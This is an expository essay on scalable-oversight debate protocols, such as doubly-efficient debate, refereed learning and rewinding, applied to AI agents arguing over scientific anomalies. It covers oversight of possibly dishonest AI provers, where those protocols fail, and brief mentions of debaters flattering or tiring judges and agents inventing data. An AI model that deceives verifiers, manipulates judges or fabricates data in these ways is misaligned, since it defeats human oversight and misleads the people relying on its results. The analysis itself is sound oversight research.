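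K depends heavily on how a conclusion uses its evidence. If a conclusion requires all of 100 nearly certain readings to be positive, lowering each reading's probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the conclusion's probability by almost 10 points, so K is close to 100. If a conclusion requires only a majority of 100 readings, each positive 90% of the time, those probabilities would have to fall nearly to one half before the verdict changed much, and K is about 2. The number of questions the verifier must ask grows with K², so the first conclusion needs about 2,500 times as many as the second. The protocol saves the verifier work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, but for some computations K grows in proportion to T. The constant in front of K² is also large, which matters to a laboratory that pays for every run.

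The noisy protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The soundness figure allows for M mistakenly answering "yes" to a false claim up to a third of the time, plus 1/15 for shading and unlucky samples. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict improves both figures, and about 130 repeats would reduce the error rate to around 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof language Lean, with slightly different constants.

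### Who can predict the measurement?

Both protocols give the oracle to the provers as well as to the verifier. Bob finds Alice's mistake by running M, which requires knowing what the oracle would reply at every step. In the noisy version, an honest Alice has to be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, even when K is 1. In the proof, she does this by querying the oracle herself many times at each of the T steps.

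When the oracle represents human judgement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reasonably interpret a prover's query as a prediction of a person's answer. Only the verifier's queries go to an actual person and require human effort, and they stop once training is over. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation may credit AI systems with too much power, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions from the provers would be enough.

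The assumption fails at the most important step when the outside source is a follow-up experiment. If the seeker and debunker could both predict what channel 412 will show at a steady temperature, the laboratory would have little need to measure it. If they query the detector themselves, as the honest provers do in the proof, they will use far more instrument time than the verifier saves.

The noisy protocol does not solve this problem, because the probabilities Alice states describe how often the oracle would answer yes if asked the same question repeatedly, not how unsure she is. If the excess in channel 412 is real and large, nearly every repeat will show it, and the correct p̂ is close to 1. If drift caused the excess, the correct p̂ is close to 0. A seeker that honestly gives the excess a 30% chance of being real is wrong in both cases, and the debunker can win by aborting without knowing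 any more than the seeker does. The protocol therefore penalizes an honest 30%, which a proper scoring rule would reward.

The theorem fits much better once the laboratory has run the follow-up measurement and put the readings in a file that both agents can see. The oracle is then partly a data archive, and an honest prover can look up its answers instead of guessing them. Debate can protect the long chain of calibration and statistics that turns those readings into a verdict. The theorem does not help with predicting the result before the measurement is made.

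### A cause has a certificate

Many claims take the form "there is a solution", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version of debate for these. Alice first announces a witness, which is a short proposed solution that may include a justification. A witness may be hard to find but is much easier to check. Alice and Bob then use one of the two protocols above to debate whether it passes a check agreed in advance. If a valid witness exists and Alice has it, she can win. If none exists, whatever she announces will fail the check, and Bob can show where. With a noisy oracle, Alice can win with probability at least 3/5 in the first case, and Bob can limit her to at most 2/5 in the second.

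The claim "There is an ordinary cause for this excess" has this form. The certificate is the cause itself, which here would be that the electronics read high when warm, along with the prediction that the excess will vanish at a steady temperature. The debunker now plays Alice and the seeker plays Bob, the reverse of the debate over the seeker's analysis. The laboratory has to check only this cause, even if the debunker considered thousands of others before finding it.

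The claim that an anomaly has no ordinary cause has no such certificate. A seeker can show that the temperature was steady, the sample clean and the code correct, and there might still be a cause that nobody has mentioned. The theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes the honest prover is given a witness and doesn't have to find one. It protects a debunker that has found the true cause, and it protects a seeker against false causes, since these fail when checked. But if a true cause exists and the debunker fails to find it, the anomaly stands, and this is consistent with the theorem. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for debunking an anomaly than for confirming one.

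The 2018 theorem has no such asymmetry. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem, and a debater with unlimited computing power could consider every cause that fits on a page. The asymmetry appears when the debaters have to be efficient, as real debaters do.

A laboratory can partly restore the balance by fixing a list of causes beforehand. If the list has 40 causes, "none of these 40 explains the excess" becomes an ordinary computation. The seeker writes down the result of each check, and the debunker names one result it thinks is wrong. This claim is weaker than the original because a cause not on the list could still explain the excess. It also fails if any one check fails. With noisy checks, K could approach 40, and the number of oracle questions grows with the square of K.

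### How few questions are enough?

Two papers from 2026 study the minimum work a judge must do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge has to read from the input and the debaters' messages combined. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity of a problem.

Their basic method is again the one-step check. Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can solve the problem. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one he says is wrong. The verifier reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit with s gates, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the verifier therefore reads about 23 bits.

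The main theorem says that the problems a verifier can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not on its content. So the verifier can decide every problem that this kind of debate can settle by reading only that many bits. It can't do much better when every input bit can matter. If it reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are fewer than 2ᵏ positions it could ever read, so it needs at least log₂ n bits. Random choices reduce this by no more than about three bits.

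In the paper's example, an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however hard the problem. That is close to the lower limit. If checking the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, the paper's formula gives up to 43 queries, which is still very few.

The theorem counts the bits the judge reads, which is the wrong unit for a laboratory, and most of those bits are the address that Bob supplies. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and does not include an oracle. The paper lists how questions about human values would affect the count as an open problem. So the judge's reading time is not the bottleneck in principle, but the theorem does not establish how many measurements a dispute needs.

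Li and colleagues count the questions put to the oracle. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice splits that one in turn. After d levels, the judge asks the oracle a single question.

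Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds, so the probability that he picks a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1 in 4. The paper calls the inverse of this probability the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 here. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could overturn the result, so ρ would be 50 and Bob should object.

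One run of the protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels (d = 3) and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching the lie. An exhaustive check would take 970,299 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ for any protocol that can learn about the oracle only by asking it questions. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average.

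This protocol is attractive for debunking because Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. He only has to understand how the sub-claims fit together, so a debunker could play his part without predicting any measurement. A seeker playing Alice has a harder task, because the theorem assumes that an honest Alice can solve every sub-problem. The oracle must also give fixed answers without noise. The argument has to be robust too, but anomaly claims tend to depend on several things all being true, such as that the calibration is right and the data are clean. When a claim needs all of its sub-claims, ρ equals their number, which is tolerable for six sub-claims but a serious problem for a hundred.

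Li and colleagues mention a trade-off in a footnote. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same dispute with only one question to the oracle, but the provers would have to work through the full tree, which has 970,299 leaves in this example. That trade-off seems good for a laboratory where measurements are scarce and computing is plentiful, except that the provers would also have to know the oracle's answer at each leaf.

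### Does the verifier need a second prover?

All the results so far depend on at least one side being honest and capable. Chen and colleagues worry about the honesty requirement because it rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting. They ask when a single prover is enough.

Suppose a computation queries a random oracle many times, and one wrong answer anywhere would change the result. A lone prover could falsify one answer, and the verifier would have to repeat nearly all the queries to be sure of finding it. An honest Bob would tell the verifier which answer to check.

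Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in two special cases. The first is a robust computation, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover must falsify more than that fraction to change the output, so random spot checks are likely to find a false answer. If ε is 10%, for instance, 22 checks have about a 90% chance of finding one. The number of checks grows with 1/ε, not with the size of the computation, although one of their protocols also needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers. The most efficient version relies on cryptography, so it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

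In the second case the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Such a function has so much algebraic structure that a false version disagrees with the true one almost everywhere, so the verifier needs to ask only one question. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert a measurement that nobody has made yet.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the robust case more efficient by rewinding the prover, which is possible with an AI system but not with a human witness. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The prover has no record of the other questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. Rewinding replaces the cryptography, and the number of oracle questions is again proportional to 1/ε.

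The method was tested on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier that sees six pixels of a picture, and the computation was a majority vote over many different sets of six pixels. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of questions the verifier asked stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The outcome of the vote could stay the same even with errors in about 30% of the answers. But the prover had to do about 60 times as much work as computing the largest votes directly.

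The guarantee from rewinding would hold for a seeker only if the verifier rewinds everywhere the prover keeps notes, which for many AI agents could include files or the web. The oracle also has to be a fixed function, whose answers don't depend on earlier questions. A laboratory can restore a language model to yesterday's state, but not a detector that has warmed up since then or a sample that the first test destroyed. The robust case also suits a large analysis with many readings better than a dispute that depends on one follow-up measurement, because a single measurement leaves nothing to spot-check and the laboratory may as well make it.

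*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) is mainly about privacy, for example whether a drug company can prove that a secret molecule passed its laboratory tests without revealing the molecule. It also shows that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, the verifier can run that opponent itself, so the debate becomes a protocol with one prover and the same guarantees. The verifier then uses the opponent's time and oracle questions in addition to its own.

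A laboratory that already had an honest, competent debunker could run it in-house as a checking program, without a contest. But training agents against each other is supposed to be how one gets such a debunker. Running it in-house could also be expensive. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest opponent may query the oracle at every step, and if those queries are real measurements, the laboratory has to pay for all of them. A separate debunker is useful because someone else does the searching and the laboratory checks only what the debunker finds.

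Chiesa and colleagues also describe a method that needs neither an opponent nor a robust computation. The laboratory digitally signs every result, and a lone prover shows that its conclusion follows from signed results. The verifier can check this without repeating any experiment. Signatures would prevent a seeker from inventing data, which is a real problem with current agents. Everyone would still have to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine readings, and genuine readings can be wrong, for example when an overheated detector reads too high.

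## Choosing between two rival models with one measurement

A laboratory with two competing models of the same detector can't find out which one predicts better by checking the steps of an argument. Refereed learning, a theory that computer scientists introduced in 2025, deals with this problem. Two provers, at least one of them honest, each promote one of the models. The verifier has to pick the better model, or one nearly as good, while measuring the truth only once. The motivating case is protein science, where models make predictions easily but each experiment to check them is expensive.

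The mapping here is again an inference, because the theory is not about anomalies. The debunker promotes the accepted law, and the seeker promotes an alternative. The laboratory is the verifier, and the follow-up experiment is its one measurement.

### One disagreement, one measurement

Call each combination of conditions that the laboratory could measure a setting, such as one channel at one temperature. A model's error rate is the probability that its prediction is wrong at a setting picked at random. The simplest protocol has four steps:

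1. The laboratory picks some settings at random and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true result at every setting.
3. If the two lists differ, the laboratory picks one setting where they differ and measures it.
4. The laboratory throws away the whole list from the prover who was wrong there. It counts each model's errors against the other list and chooses the model with fewer errors.

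Suppose the accepted law predicts no excess in any of the detector's 1,000 channels, while the seeker's alternative predicts an excess in every channel above 400. The laboratory picks five channels:

| Channel | Law predicts | Alternative predicts | Seeker reports | Debunker reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | None | None | None | None |
| 412 | None | Excess | Excess | None |
| 530 | None | Excess | Excess | None |
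| 655 | None | Excess | Excess | Excess |
| 903 | None | Excess | Excess | None |

The provers disagree about channels 412, 530 and 903. The laboratory measures channel 412, finds no excess, and then uses only the debunker's list. By that list, the law is wrong in one channel and the alternative is wrong in three, so the laboratory chooses the law.

The laboratory uses the measurement only to decide which prover to believe. It then chooses between the models using four results that it never measured. It can rely on these results because an honest prover reports the truth even when it counts against the model the prover promotes, as the debunker does for channel 655.

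Channel 655 also shows a difference between refereed learning and the seeker-debunker game. The channel has an excess that the law doesn't explain, which is what a seeker should find. Refereed learning still chooses the law over its rival because it selects the model with fewer errors, even if that model is false.

Five channels are too few to choose reliably between the models. If the two error rates differ by 10 percentage points, about 600 random settings are enough to identify the better model 95% of the time. If they differ by one point, it takes about 60,000. The laboratory still measures only one of these settings, but an honest prover has to know the result at all of them.

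### When the models rarely differ

A new effect may appear only under unusual conditions. Suppose there are a billion settings, each a combination of channel, temperature and voltage, and the two models make different predictions at only 100 of them. A random sample of 600 settings would almost certainly miss all 100. The models make the same predictions at every other setting, so results from those settings can't show which model is better.

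The laboratory would like to sample only from the 100 settings where the models differ. The provers can search for these settings, but a dishonest prover might offer only the ones that suit its model. Certifiable sampling prevents this by having one prover state how many differing settings there are in total and in each half of a list of all the settings. The other prover disputes the count for one half, and the two keep halving that part of the list, as in the debate over a long computation, until a single setting remains after about 30 rounds. The laboratory then computes both models' predictions for that setting and checks whether the first prover's count was right.

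Once the laboratory knows that the models differ at 100 settings, it draws a random number, say 37, and asks for the 37th of those settings in a fixed order. It checks that the models differ there and uses the halving method again to confirm that exactly 36 of the others come before it in the order. Neither prover can influence the draw. The procedure uses only the models' predictions, so it takes no instrument time.

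The laboratory can now measure at settings drawn this way. With yes-or-no predictions, exactly one model is right at each. If the worse model makes more than 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one overall, the better one is wrong at fewer than 1/(2 + ε) of the settings where they differ. For ε = 1, that is fewer than a third, so if the laboratory measures 25 such settings and chooses the model that was right more often, it will pick the better one about 96% of the time. For ε = 0.1, it would need about 1,200 measurements for similar accuracy. The number of measurements doesn't depend on how rare the differing settings are.

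If the provers already know the true results, the laboratory can ask them for the values and measure only one point of disagreement, as before. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[L(h_{\text{chosen}})\le(1+\varepsilon)\min\{L(h_0),L(h_1)\}\big]\ge 1-\beta$$

Here h₀ and h₁ are the two models, L is the error rate, and β is a failure probability set by the laboratory. For example, if the better model is wrong at 2% of settings and ε is 0.5, the chosen model is wrong at no more than 3% of them, except with probability β. The proof is simplest when all settings are equally likely, but it also works for any distribution whose probabilities the laboratory can look up.

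When predictions are numbers, the size of an error also matters. The laboratory samples settings more often where the two predictions are further apart, since at least one model must be far from the truth there. It scores each model by its share of the combined error. If the models predict 100 and 140 counts and the detector records 110, the errors are 10 and 30, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The laboratory chooses the model with the lower average score. This guarantee is weaker, with 3 + ε in place of 1 + ε, so the chosen model's average error could be a little over three times the better model's.

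Statisticians have long placed measurements where models disagree. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) explains that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975 to hold one model fixed and choose measurement points that maximize its distance from the closest version of the other. Refereed learning adds a way to find such points with help from people or machines that the laboratory doesn't trust.

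### Limits on any protocol

Some of refereed learning's requirements are provably unavoidable, including that the laboratory can choose where to measure. Suppose it has to rely on readings at random settings, as it would with an archive, and the models differ only at one setting that comes up once in a million readings. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if its own model were true. The laboratory can't tell which prover is lying until the rare setting comes up, so it needs on the order of a million readings, compared with just one if it can choose the setting.

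The laboratory must also know how often each setting comes up. Suppose each model is wrong at one setting, but the first model's bad setting comes up once in a million readings and the second model's bad setting never comes up. The second model is better, but measuring at both settings would show only that each model makes one mistake. Without a table of the settings' probabilities, the laboratory again has to wait for the rare reading.

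For a model of proteins, the table could reflect which proteins researchers work with. Deciding what the table should contain is harder for a law of nature, which is supposed to hold at every setting. If the laboratory gives unusual conditions very little weight, a law that fails only under those conditions will still have a very low error rate.

The provers' task can be extremely hard too. For example, a logic puzzle with 40 true-or-false variables has about a trillion possible combinations of values, and a solution is a combination that satisfies a list of short conditions. One model outputs 1 when the values solve the puzzle and the first variable is true. The other outputs 1 when they solve it and the first variable is false. The models differ only at solutions, so if the puzzle has none, they are identical and nobody can do better than guess which one produced the data. A protocol with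 fast provers would therefore give a fast way to tell whether such puzzles have solutions, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

A laboratory can avoid this problem if it accepts a fixed margin of error, such as one percentage point. It can then use the simple protocol with random settings, which needs little computing. The search is also manageable if each model depends on only a few inputs. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, of which each model uses ten, the provers have to consider at most about a million combinations. Many physical models depend on only a few inputs, but a neural network that has learned to imitate the detector might not.

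### What must hold in a laboratory

The version with one measurement therefore depends on four conditions:

- Both sides state what their model predicts at every setting.
- At least one prover reports honestly and knows the true result at every setting the laboratory asks about.
- The laboratory can measure the truth at whatever setting it chooses.
- The measurement is exact, and repeating it gives the same answer.

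Exact repetition is difficult even with computers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for settling disputes between computing providers hired to train the same neural network. The system finds the first training step where their results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ. A referee recomputes only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole network.

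But honest providers with different chips can also get different results, because the chips add numbers in different orders and round along the way. Arun and colleagues had to write software that makes every chip use the same order, which added about 60% overhead to running a small language model. Nobody can do the same for a detector, whose readings scatter and may all share a fault. The laboratory could decide in advance how large a difference counts as a disagreement, but the guarantee would need a new proof.

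### When the honest prover doesn't know

The condition that an honest prover knows the true results is hardest to meet for anomalies. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents predict the results of experiments they haven't seen. They gave twelve leading models the details of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the experiments by outcome. The agents had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and access to the web, but not to the papers that reported the results.

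On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0, the best model averaged 0.478. In a typical run, 64% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra computing did not help. One model ran almost five times as long at its highest effort setting but scored no better.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the quantity being predicted. For one set of battery electrolytes, every model ranked the liquids' conductivity almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.89. When the models ranked electrolytes by the range of voltages each could withstand, none scored above 0.07. A prover might therefore predict routine quantities well but be nearly useless for others. An anomaly seems more likely to involve a quantity that the prover predicts badly.

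If the laboratory happens to measure where an honest prover guessed wrong, it can't tell that prover from a liar, so it rejects the honest list and adopts the other one. If both provers make the same mistake, it is harder to detect, because they agree and the laboratory has no reason to measure. This risk is serious for AI provers. The rankings that Tu and colleagues collected had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Choosing provers from different companies might not help much if they have learned the same wrong rules of thumb.

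A prover could admit that it doesn't know, if the protocol allowed it to. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts are good at recognizing when they don't know. The experts predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% for outcomes they thought unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% for those they thought most predictable. Older AI models such as GPT-5.2 were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they thought the outcome was.

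It seems better not to ask the provers to predict measurement results. Certifiable sampling only requires them to compute where the two models differ. The laboratory then makes all the measurements, perhaps 25 instead of one.

If one of the two models is exactly right, a single measurement is enough to choose between them. The other model must be wrong wherever they differ, so the laboratory can measure at any such setting and reject the model that fails. This classic crucial experiment works for a seeker and a debunker who each hold that their own model is true, as long as the reading is clear enough to rule one out. But if the law and the seeker's alternative are both false, the measurement may favour either.

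### A seeker without a rival model

So far the seeker has had an alternative to the law, but often it will have only a misfit, such as a channel that reads too high for no known reason. The claim that the law is wrong doesn't predict what channel 413 will show, so there are no settings to sample where two predictions differ. Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for new effects without a theory of what to expect. *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning* (2024) describes a kind of test in which the alternative is only that the accepted description of the data is false.

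This generality lowers sensitivity, as *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose channel 412 reads high by an amount that chance would produce one time in a thousand, and the other 999 channels scatter about as much as expected. A standard chi-squared test, which adds up the squared misfits of all 1,000 channels, would give an unremarkable p-value of about 0.42. A test for an excess in channel 412 alone, if that channel had been chosen beforehand, would give 0.001. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) stresses that the two kinds of test answer different questions, though physicists sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

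A badly chosen rival model can be worse than none. *Learning New Physics from a Machine* (2018) warns that an unjustified guess about the new effect can leave a test completely unable to detect a real one. If the seeker's rival model predicts an excess in channel 413 but the real excess is in channel 412, the laboratory may measure channel 413, find nothing and uphold the law.

Some philosophers of science think that a misfit alone can't overturn a theory. *On the intertheoretic competition hypothesis* attributes the popularity of this view largely to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists reject a theory only when they have another to put in its place. Critics reply that scientists have sometimes rejected a theory without a successor, and they cite the Copernican Revolution. The seeker-debunker game doesn't depend on the answer, because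 it rewards anomalies that survive testing whether or not anybody gives up the law. But if Kuhn is right, a seeker that reports only misfits will produce a growing list of puzzles and no new theory.

The seeker can always build a minimal rival by copying the law and changing one entry to predict an excess in channel 412 at a steady temperature. A claim specific enough to test already amounts to such a model. The rival and the law differ only at that setting, where the laboratory would have measured even without any theory, so refereed learning adds nothing in this case.

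A more ambitious seeker could learn a rival model from the data. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) examines a method that searches a large family of models for the one that best fits the observations, while controlling for the chance that it is only fitting noise. The method was more sensitive to small departures from the expected data than the other general-purpose tests it was compared with. The seeker could fit its rival to the archive and commit to it before any new measurement. The provers would then find settings outside the archive where the rival and the law disagree, and the laboratory would measure at some of them. A rival that had only fitted the archive's noise would probably predict those measurements poorly.

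## What a follow-up experiment can and cannot decide

A rival model with predictions fixed in advance is useful only if a measurement can settle the dispute. In AI debate, a debater can flatter, confuse or tire out the human judge, and training will reward these tactics whenever they win. The seeker-debunker game removes this known weakness by replacing the judge with an instrument, such as a detector, whose counts don't depend on how well either agent writes.

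The agents could still try to influence the people who build the apparatus and correct its readings. Physicists keep their hopes from biasing these corrections by hiding the answer from themselves. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, where a team measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists outside the team set the frequency of the clock that timed the data and kept it secret. Each analysis group also worked with its own unknown offset. The team learned the true clock frequency only after freezing every correction, so nobody could steer the result towards or away from the theoretical prediction. A laboratory could hide the answer in the same way from a seeker and a debunker that argue over corrections.

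A follow-up experiment establishes only what one apparatus reads under one set of conditions. This is narrower than the questions a person can judge, such as whether an argument is sound or a study has a serious flaw. People have to infer whether the reading breaks a scientific law, and they need many assumptions to do it.

### One law and many assumptions

The law in the running example doesn't predict the reading in channel 412 by itself. The prediction also assumes that the laboratory calibrated the channel correctly, that the electronics count each signal once, that no stray source sits nearby, that the software subtracts the background properly, and that the constants in the calculation are accurate. Let L be the law, A₁ to Aₙ these auxiliary assumptions, and O the predicted reading. Logic then gives only

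$$(L \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lnot O \Rightarrow (\lnot L \lor \lnot A_1 \lor \dots \lor \lnot A_n)$$

A wrong reading shows that at least one item on the list is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in a 1906 book on physical theory.

Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory is 99.9% sure of the law and 99% sure of each of 20 auxiliary assumptions. Suppose too that these are independent and that the prediction fails if any of them is false. The chance that the law or at least one assumption is false is then about 18%, nearly all of it from the assumptions. When the prediction fails, the probability that the law is false rises only from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If the laboratory then confirms 19 of the 20 assumptions beyond doubt, that probability reaches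 about 9%.

Follow-up experiments make progress by shortening the list of assumptions that could be at fault. Holding the temperature steady removes the assumption that temperature made no difference, though it adds a smaller one, that the thermometer works. Duhem held that logic alone cannot settle which assumption to give up, and that physicists need "good sense" to decide. This brings human judgement back into a game that was supposed to do without it.

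The list is especially long in particle physics. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, point out that nobody observes a quark or a Higgs boson directly. Physicists infer these particles from energy deposits in detectors, using simulations of every step from the theory to the deposits, including the detector's response. An error in the simulation can spread through the whole analysis and produce a false discovery. A machine-learning classifier may also learn to recognise a drift in calibration instead of the physics, and a seeker trained to find deviations could easily do the same.

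### Twenty million runs

Debate theory deals with unreliable answers by asking the same question many times. In the noisy-oracle protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent can stop the debate at any step and have the verifier check a stated probability against repeated answers. The published number of repeats is

$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and K measures how strongly the conclusion depends on the oracle's probabilities. Even for K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million. The check takes 230 days if each run of the detector takes a second, and about 380,000 years if each run takes a week, like the repeat measurement of channel 412. The honest debaters need even more data, about 80 million samples each at every step of a million-step argument.

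An ordinary laboratory would ask for far less. To estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, about 185 independent runs are enough, whatever the probability is. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 184.4$$

Most of the difference between 185 and 20 million runs comes from precision. The protocol requires an estimate accurate to within 1/1200, which is 120 times finer than 0.1. The number of runs grows with the square of the precision, so this multiplies it by 14,400. The protocol also requires 98% confidence instead of 95%, which increases the number of runs by about a quarter.

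The remaining factor of six arises because the proof uses a looser inequality than Hoeffding's. With Hoeffding's, about 3.3 million runs would give the same assurance. The constant 150 is also larger than necessary. With d = 20K, the same proof still gives a completeness of about 59% and a soundness of about 44%, which are on the required sides of one half, and the check would need only about 59,000 runs. However, the laboratory would then have to repeat the whole debate more often to get a reliable majority. The published constants were therefore not chosen to minimize the number of runs, and 20 million is not a firm requirement. The machine-checked version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if they are unsure.

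Many disputes over anomalies don't need that much precision. Suppose an excess would appear in at least 95% of runs if the seeker is right, but in at most 5% if the debunker's ordinary cause is the explanation. A majority vote over three runs would then be wrong less than 1% of the time, provided the runs' errors are independent.

### Errors that all the runs share

The theorem assumes independence, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a noisy oracle as one whose responses are independent random variables. No step of the protocol tests this assumption. Successive runs of a detector share a calibration, a room and a computer program, so their errors may be correlated. Even a weak correlation limits what repetition can achieve. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.01, then 20 million runs give no more information about the average than 100 independent runs.

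A systematic error is worse, because it shifts every run in the same direction. The protocol rejects a stated probability that differs from the measured frequency by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 for K = 1, or about 0.17 percentage points. Suppose an excess really appears in 50% of runs, but a fault makes the detector report an excess in 50.2% of them. After 20 million runs, the measured frequency is uncertain by only about 0.01 points, so the verifier will almost always rule against an honest seeker that states 50%, and extra runs make that wrong verdict more certain. A seeker that knew about the fault could win by stating 50.2%.

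The theorem is still correct in this case. It guarantees that the verdict agrees with the oracle, whose probabilities it treats as the truth. That is reasonable if the question is what people would judge on reflection. If the question is about a law of nature, the laboratory also needs an argument that the detector's readings agree with the world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

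Shared errors already matter in the Fermilab experiment. Its final result has a statistical uncertainty of 98 parts per billion and a systematic uncertainty of 78, and constants from other experiments contribute about 22. The total is 127, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An unlimited supply of muons would eliminate the statistical uncertainty but leave a total of 81 parts per billion. Aguillard and colleagues assume that nearly all the systematic errors are the same in every period of data-taking, so averaging over six years does not reduce them.

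Human judges make systematic errors as well. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explains that repeating a question can average out random mistakes, but avoiding systematic ones requires different questions. It proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite that share of the answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can then win only with an argument that still holds after those answers are changed. A laboratory could borrow this rule by letting the debunker strike out all the readings from any one instrument, which would defeat any claim that rests on a single instrument.

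Irving also warns that an error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally face, while trained debaters steer towards unusual ones that people get wrong. An anomaly search has this problem from the start. If one channel in 1,000 is faulty, the detector is 99.9% reliable when every channel counts equally, but the seeker will report the faulty channel.

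Extra evidence can also look more independent than it is. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post about prover-estimator debate, examines a majority vote over supposedly independent pieces of evidence. It argues that a prover can supply correlated evidence that the judge has no way to distinguish from independent evidence. A seeker that presents five analyses of one detector's readings would be supplying this kind of evidence, perhaps unintentionally.

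### What one pass is worth

Suppose that 1% of the seeker's claims are genuine anomalies. A genuine anomaly passes the follow-up 90% of the time (the test's power). A false one passes 5% of the time, either by chance or because it has an ordinary cause that the follow-up did not control for. These rates are the same as in the earlier example of the debunker's check, so a claim that passes has the same chance of being genuine, only about 15%. A failed follow-up is more decisive, since it lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

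A second pass can raise the probability a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the two tests share sources of error. If the second pass comes from another apparatus with the same power and false-pass rate, and its errors are independent of the original's, the probability rises from 15% to 77%. If the laboratory instead repeats the test on the same apparatus, and 4 of the 5 percentage points of false passes come from faults that persist, the probability rises only to 17%.

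| Evidence so far | Probability that the anomaly is genuine |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Follow-up failed | 0.1% |
| Follow-up passed | 15% |
| Passed twice on the same apparatus | 17% |
| Passed once on each of two independent apparatuses | 77% |

A second apparatus counts as independent only if it would fail for different reasons than the original. A copy of the detector with the same design and calibration lamp could easily repeat the original mistake. The Fermilab team compared the water-based probe that calibrated its magnetic field with a helium-based instrument, and the two differed by 1.7 standard deviations. It also compared the probe with one that a Japanese group had built to another design, and those two agreed only in later rounds. Because of these comparisons, the team added 25 parts per billion to its stated uncertainty, which would have been too small if it had compared the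 probe only with itself.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, were reaching its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to travel the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 18 metres ahead of it. The team had timed about 16,000 neutrinos and put the effect at six standard deviations after allowing for the systematic errors it knew about.

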